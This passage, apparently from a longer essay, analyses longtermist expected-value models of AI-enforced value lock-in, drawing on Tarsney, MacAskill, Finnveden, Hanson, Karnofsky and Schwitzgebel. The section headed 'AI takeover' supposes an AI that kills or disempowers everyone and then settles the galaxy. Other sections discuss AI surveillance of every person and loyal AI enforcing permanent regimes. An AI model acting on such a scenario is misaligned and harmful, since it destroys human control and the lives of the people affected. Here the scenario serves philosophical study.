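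The replies show that the historical evidence does not settle the question. Nobody in the bombing studies was trying to keep the cities poor, and nobody had an army that could not disobey. The evidence does suggest a high *r* for ordinary reforms, including AI policy reforms that no such system enforces. It also suggests that removing a single cause of change may achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging.

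### Change from within

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about immortality in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning would leave untouched, as some people expect.

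The checks that Finnveden and colleagues propose do not depend on such a module. If each copy drifts at random, a majority vote among many copies removes the drift. But a vote does not help against a flaw that every copy shares, and a bad argument that persuades one copy of the original mind may persuade them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could keep its systems away from any topic that caused trouble, even if this meant halting philosophy or technology. Such a freeze would also reduce software rot, much of which happens because other systems change. But an institution that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

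These safeguards would work best for rulers willing to stop learning. A society that locked in a commitment to careful reflection would have to let its conclusions change, so it could not treat every change as a fault. Its procedures might last for millions of years while its values changed.

Rebellion looks easier to prevent. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and loyal AI systems would do neither. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. Using that much to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If prices fell sixfold every decade, the slowest historical trend that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the yearly cost would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years. Their main worry here is hacking, because one successful attack might do more damage in a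 centralized world than in a divided one.

### Disasters, rivals and aliens

Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. The risk to an AI civilization should be even lower, because it could not catch a biological disease and could use nuclear power to survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption. As far as natural disasters are concerned, lock-in could therefore last millions of years.

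Competition between societies is harder to rule out as a source of change. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky concedes that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including aging and natural events, but sees no particular reason why it would stop governments from attacking one another. War might still end if a lead of a few months in AI became the equivalent of centuries of progress and left one power in charge, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

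Even if competition continued, Karnofsky thinks the result might be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings filling the galaxy. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, but it could be very stable.

Hanson doubts that a single power will take over. Only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems to him capable of producing that outcome, and he considers it unlikely: a single AI rapidly outgrows the rest of humanity combined. In the 2025 essay, MacAskill still expects explosive progress to leave one country or alliance far ahead, but he also describes lock-in without a takeover. Two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey the same treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems. Both routes require strong central control, and Hanson fears that institutions powerful enough to limit competition would cause the lock-in they were meant to prevent.

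Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to upset a lock-in that had lasted that long. This is a good objection to the word "forever", but one encounter per billion years adds only about 10⁻⁹ to *r*, which is less than 1/100,000 of Tarsney's threshold with settlement. The encounter also might not end the lock-in if neither side can conquer territory that the other already holds.

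Distance could also weaken lock-in, because settlers thousands of light years apart could not consult one another before acting, and their values might diverge. Finnveden and colleagues answer that each expedition could carry the same error-corrected goals and a fixed procedure for settling disputes if two groups later met. Some divergence would do limited damage in Tarsney's model, which adds up value star by star. If one star system in a thousand changed its values, the rest would keep theirs unless the changed system could conquer them. MacAskill expects that star systems may be so easy to defend that their first settlers could keep them indefinitely.

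### Feasible is not the same as likely

Most of *AGI and Lock-in* concerns what people could do if they tried hard enough. Finnveden and colleagues say that almost nobody may want to create an institution that they themselves could never change, but they give reasons to expect some attempts. Rulers who faced very rapid change might need a more stable order just to live out their own lives, and extending that stability might then take little extra effort. A very rich society could afford lock-in without making anyone poorer. Karnofsky adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that rejects it has to keep rejecting it, while a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to establish it.

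In Tarsney's framework, doubt about whether lock-in will happen lowers the expected value much less than doubt about whether it would last, because a low probability of lock-in reduces the expected value only in proportion. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to an AI lock-in with an *r* of 10⁻⁷, and otherwise expects one nullifying event per century, should still give the state about a 1 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. As with the extinction grant, the skeptic therefore has to be very confident that no such lock-in will occur, and the objections above don't justify that much confidence.

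### When the project itself changes *r*

Tarsney treats nullifying events as independent of the philanthropist's choice, so the same *r* applies to both grants. Many projects concerned with lock-in break this assumption because they aim to make a state more or less durable. A group might strengthen constitutional protections for democracy, or insist that any AI-enforced treaty let later generations vote to end it.

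Suppose a state has probability *q* of existing at the boundary and makes the world better or worse by v(t) in year t, with v(t) negative for a bad state. If the world never returns to that state after leaving it, a project that changes the rate of leaving from r₀ to r₁ is worth

q × ∫ v(t) · [e^(−r₁t) − e^(−r₀t)] dt, for t from 0 to t_f

If a bad regime will rule an Earth-bound civilization in year 1,000 whatever anyone does now, then *q* is 1. A voting clause that raised the regime's chance of ending each year from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ would cut its expected duration from a million years to 100,000. Tarsney's formula would give the clause no value, because the clause does not change who rules in year 1,000 and *p* is therefore zero.

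## Would the difference have arisen anyway, and would it stay good?

A million-year lock-in would make little difference if the same state would soon have arisen without it. Tarsney's *r* includes both events that would end S and events that would bring it about.

Tarsney's values for the existential-risk grant, with space settlement, illustrate how much this matters. Suppose S ends at a rate of 10⁻⁶ a year. If S would never arise without the grant, *r* is 10⁻⁶ and the grant is worth about 4.7×10⁷ V. If S would arise anyway at a rate of 10⁻³ a year, *r* is about 10⁻³ and the grant is worth about 3.4×10⁻⁴ V, roughly 140 billion times less. In that second case, even making S last forever would raise the grant's value by less than half a percent.

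These rates are only illustrative. Tarsney assumes that replacements for a lost civilization would appear at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁶ a year. A rate of 10⁻³ is more plausible for a law or a moral belief, since many people may be working toward the same one.

### Rival lock-ins and open futures

Whether an AI lock-in passes this test depends on what would happen without it. Suppose someone is certain to use AI to lock in a world constitution, but may choose either constitution A or constitution B. Each would last a million years on average. The full difference between them lasts until one of them falls, so *r* is about 2×10⁻⁶. With the same illustrative values, tipping the choice toward the better constitution is worth about 10 million V.

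MacAskill considers a case like this when he asks whether the United States or China will dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. He thinks either country's system of government might change a great deal over time. Which country dominates could still affect how well the future goes, so he does not require a locked-in state to stay the same in every respect.

If the alternative to constitution A is a society that keeps debating and amending its laws, its people might adopt the best parts of A themselves. If they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each year, *r* would be about 10⁻³ and nearly all the value would disappear. Locking in a good principle therefore achieves least when free people would probably have come to accept it anyway.

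Other projects aim to keep the future open by preventing a bad lock-in. A society that stays open could still fall into the same lock-in later. If the risk were one in a thousand each year, preventing it once would delay it by about a thousand years on average. But the society might settle into a good and stable arrangement first. If that were as likely each year as the bad lock-in, preventing the lock-in once would have a 50 percent chance of making a lasting difference. A constant *r* doesn't capture this, because the danger would fall sharply once the society had settled.

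### Who would come after humanity?

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that even human extinction, seemingly the clearest case of an irreversible change, might not permanently leave this part of the universe without a civilization. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 percent. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, rather than whether anyone does.

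A 50 percent chance over 500 million years corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.4×10⁻⁹ a year. The table compares this with two of Tarsney's figures.

| Rate of replacement | Per year | Chance within 1 million years | Chance within 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's 50 percent for a new species | 1.4×10⁻⁹ | 0.14% | 50% |
| Tarsney's threshold for an Earth-bound humanity | 1.2×10⁻⁸ | 1.2% | 99.8% |
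| Tarsney's ceiling for replacements of every kind | 10⁻⁶ | 63% | practically 100% |

Tarsney suspects that the possibility of a new species is enough by itself to exceed the Earth-bound threshold, but this would be true only if one were nearly certain to evolve in the time available. MacAskill puts the chance at "more than 50 percent", which is consistent with near certainty but doesn't imply it. A chance of exactly 50 percent would lower the grant's maximum value to an Earth-bound humanity only from 6 V to about 4.3 V.

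MacAskill suggests that replacement civilizations might reduce the value of preventing extinction by 75 percent, if they would be as good as ours on average. This is consistent with a one-in-four chance that neither a new species nor aliens would replace us. But over the next million years, a new species would very rarely arrive in time to matter, and the constant rate probably overstates even that chance because evolution is slow. The objection is therefore much stronger for someone who counts billions of years than for someone who counts millions.

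The figure for aliens is much harder to estimate. MacAskill gives no date for their arrival, and Tarsney cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often civilizations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

### AI takeover

Suppose an AI kills or disempowers everyone and then settles the galaxy. The universe would still contain an intelligent civilization, so S, as Tarsney defines it for the grant, would still hold. MacAskill thinks an AI that took over would probably go on to build a civilization like this. A grant that prevented such a takeover would have a *p* of zero in Tarsney's example, however terrible it would have been for the people alive at the time.

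Tarsney lists artificial superintelligence among the existential risks that settling space would do little to reduce, but under his definition of S, it counts as an existential risk only if it leaves no civilization behind. Applying the model to AI takeover requires redefining S, perhaps as "a civilization guided by humane values." The yearly value per star then becomes the difference in value between that civilization and the one AI would build.

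This difference could be large, small or negative. If the AI civilization's machines felt nothing, a utilitarian would value it no more than an empty universe, and Tarsney's figures would stand. If it were 99 percent as good as the human one, only a hundredth of the value would be at stake, and the threshold for *r* would fall from 1.35×10⁻⁴ to about 4.3×10⁻⁵. If it were better than the human one, preventing the takeover would make the far future worse.

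MacAskill uses this to challenge longtermists who work only on survival because they think it hopeless to predict how good a surviving civilization would be. They contradict themselves if they also say that AI rule would be worse in the long run, since that is such a prediction. If they are willing to make it, he sees no strong reason for them to refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. They could answer that human futures resemble one another more than they resemble AI futures, but MacAskill replies that human futures probably differ enormously in value too. He is right that both comparisons are of the same kind, but a person can reasonably be more confident about one than the other.

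### A civilization that wanders between good and bad

Tarsney raises a related worry, which he called "Neutral Attractors" in drafts, about his own example. A large civilization might last for ages without staying good, because its institutions and morals could drift between good and bad. If the good and bad periods canceled out, ensuring its survival would have an expected value close to zero.

He doubts this because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly, which would be unlikely. Suppose good and bad eras alternate at random, and a year of a bad era does as much harm as a year of a good era does good. If good eras last 1,010 years on average and bad ones 1,000, the civilization is worth about half a percent as much as one that is always good. At an *r* of 10⁻⁶, the grant would still be worth about 236,000 V. It would fall to 1 V only if the two averages matched to within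 about one part in 24 million.

The reply is much weaker when *r* is higher. When *r* is 10⁻⁴, the grant is worth only 3.3 V even if every era is good. It is therefore worth less than public health if the civilization spends less than about 65 percent of its time in good eras, which would not require a coincidence.

Even at a low *r*, the reply shows only that the balance is unlikely to be zero. If bad eras lasted slightly longer, an empty universe would be better. Someone with no evidence about whether good or bad eras last longer might reasonably consider both equally likely. Longtermists need a reason to expect more good than bad. One possible reason is that most people use their power to get what they want, and few want misery for its own sake.

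Wandering is a bigger problem for those who hope to improve values, because it can undo their work even if good and bad don't balance out. If good and bad eras each last about 1,000 years, a civilization that starts in a good era gradually loses its advantage over one that starts in a bad era, exactly as if *r* were 2×10⁻³.

Some kinds of random change do not erase an intervention's expected effect. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral quality moves up or down one step at a time, with equal probability. Someone who raises it from +2 to +3 improves its expected position by one step at every later date, although it will not stay at +3. This holds only if the scale has no top or bottom. Otherwise, where the society started will eventually make no difference to where it is likely to be.

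An AI lock-in could stop things from drifting, but it might fix the wrong things in place. For example, a constitution that protected only biological humans could be excellent when AI began enforcing it but dreadful once most conscious minds were digital. The state S would persist unchanged but would no longer be better than its absence.

### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can be justified in expecting any action available today to have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. In the infinite version of the argument, even a small chance that actions have endless good and bad effects makes their total expected value undefined. The two finite versions bear more directly on Tarsney's model.

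Schwitzgebel's argument from cluelessness is that people cannot tell which actions would turn out well over a billion years. He invents scenarios to show how easily the usual advice can be reversed. In one, humanity is almost sure to destroy itself within 10,000 years and would ruin the planet for other species in the process. Suppose Earth is worth X a year with humans, X/100 with only other species, and X/200 after the ruin. Over a billion years, the total is about 5 million X if humanity carries on and 10 million X if it dies out peacefully now. Dolphins or bonobos might also give rise to a gentler civilization than ours.

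In Schwitzgebel's other story, a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity but frightens the survivors into greater caution. If their risk of extinction falls from 2 percent to 1.9 percent a century, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 13.3 to 14.0 percent, even counting the risk from the war itself. Schwitzgebel argues that we have no good way to judge between such stories and the longtermists' own, not that we should start a nuclear war. He denies that anyone is entitled even to odds of 50.1 to 49.9, which would be enough to guide a choice when the stakes are so large.

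The same numbers give the opposite answer over shorter periods. After 1,000 years, the chance of survival would be about 82 percent without the war and 78 percent with it, and survival would be more likely with the war only over periods longer than about 5,000 years. If the scare reduced the risk to only 1.95 percent a century, the war's advantage at 10,000 years would disappear. This sensitivity supports Schwitzgebel's view that such conclusions rest on invented figures. The example also shows why we can be ignorant about the very distant future without being equally ignorant about the next thousand years.

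In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), Richard Yetter Chappell had answered an earlier post by Schwitzgebel. He thinks changes such as economic growth, basic research and robust liberal institutions improve humanity's prospects by default, because they increase people's general ability to solve problems. They could backfire, but he thinks that would take a special explanation. He compares treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely to refusing to save a drowning child because the child might grow up to be the next Hitler.

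In the comments, Schwitzgebel replied that greater abilities include the ability to destroy ourselves, and that technology has plausibly made the 21st century more dangerous than the 17th. Chappell granted that some technologies bring new dangers and said people should assess them case by case.

Chappell's defaults are reasonable for the next few centuries and perhaps for thousands of years, while the relevant institutions and knowledge still exist in some form. Over millions of years, they help only if the early advantage leads to something durable, such as survival or a good lock-in. They offer very little guidance over a billion years, when even the species in charge may be different. Lock-in makes it somewhat easier to judge whether an effect is good or bad, because a regime built to be cruel would stay cruel for as long as its goals held. But deciding whether to prevent such a regime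 also requires some idea of what would take its place.

### Compounding odds

In the remaining argument, Schwitzgebel grants that people might guess the right direction but holds that the expected effect would still be negligible. For an action to matter in a billion years, a chain of events must connect it to the distant benefit. The chain breaks if something counteracts the action or makes it redundant. These possibilities closely match Tarsney's negative and positive events. If the chain has a 50 percent chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10^1,000,000.

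Schwitzgebel also considers a more favorable case, in which humanity survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values. Even if the chance of a later break were only 1 percent per million years, the effect would have a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a billion years. He doubts that AI could bind creative, intelligent descendants to present values for so long. A rigid system might also endanger them by responding badly to problems its founders had not foreseen.

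His arithmetic is correct, but he treats the rate as known. Someone who gives a one-in-a-thousand probability to a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ a year should give the effect at least a 0.09 percent chance of lasting a billion years, about twenty times his more favorable figure. In a 2023 draft of the article, Schwitzgebel recommends lowering one's confidence sharply with every tenfold increase in the promised benefit. The value of Tarsney's grant rises about ten-thousandfold when *r* drops from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, so the lower rate would have to be about ten thousand times less probable to contribute no more to the expected value than the higher one. Nobody knows enough about the rate to justify lowering the probability that much.

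Chappell suggests two ways the danger might fall. People could spread across many star systems, so that no single disaster would reach them all, or a very powerful, friendly AI could stop people from doing grave harm. Control by such an AI would be a lock-in, so it would raise the same doubts about whether a lock-in would be good. Schwitzgebel replied that a credence of about 1 percent in such long survival might be reasonable, which would only divide the stakes by 100, but he said he was still wavering.

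These routes are much easier to defend for a million years than for a billion, because the same confidence over a billion years requires a rate a thousand times lower. The argument for a billion years therefore depends on remote possibilities again.

### Where to stop counting

The case for Tarsney's grant could still hold even if Schwitzgebel is right about everything beyond a billion years. At an *r* of 10⁻⁸, for instance, 99 percent of the grant's value arrives within a billion years. How much earlier the effects become unpredictable matters more. Schwitzgebel leaves this open, and mentions ten thousand, a million and ten million years as possibilities.

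Which of these dates is chosen decides the result. With Tarsney's cautious values and no nullifying events, the first 10,000 years beyond his boundary are worth only 0.14 V, the first 100,000 about 1,400 V, and the first million about 14 million V. The grant's value overtakes that of public health after roughly 16,400 years.

Schwitzgebel would plan for about a thousand years, which he thinks is long enough to justify taking AI risk seriously. On Tarsney's figures, a thousand years of civilization at today's level are worth 6×10⁸ V. A 2×10⁻¹⁴ chance of saving them is worth about 0.00001 V, far less than the public health grant. A 10⁻⁷ chance for the same money would be worth 60 V.
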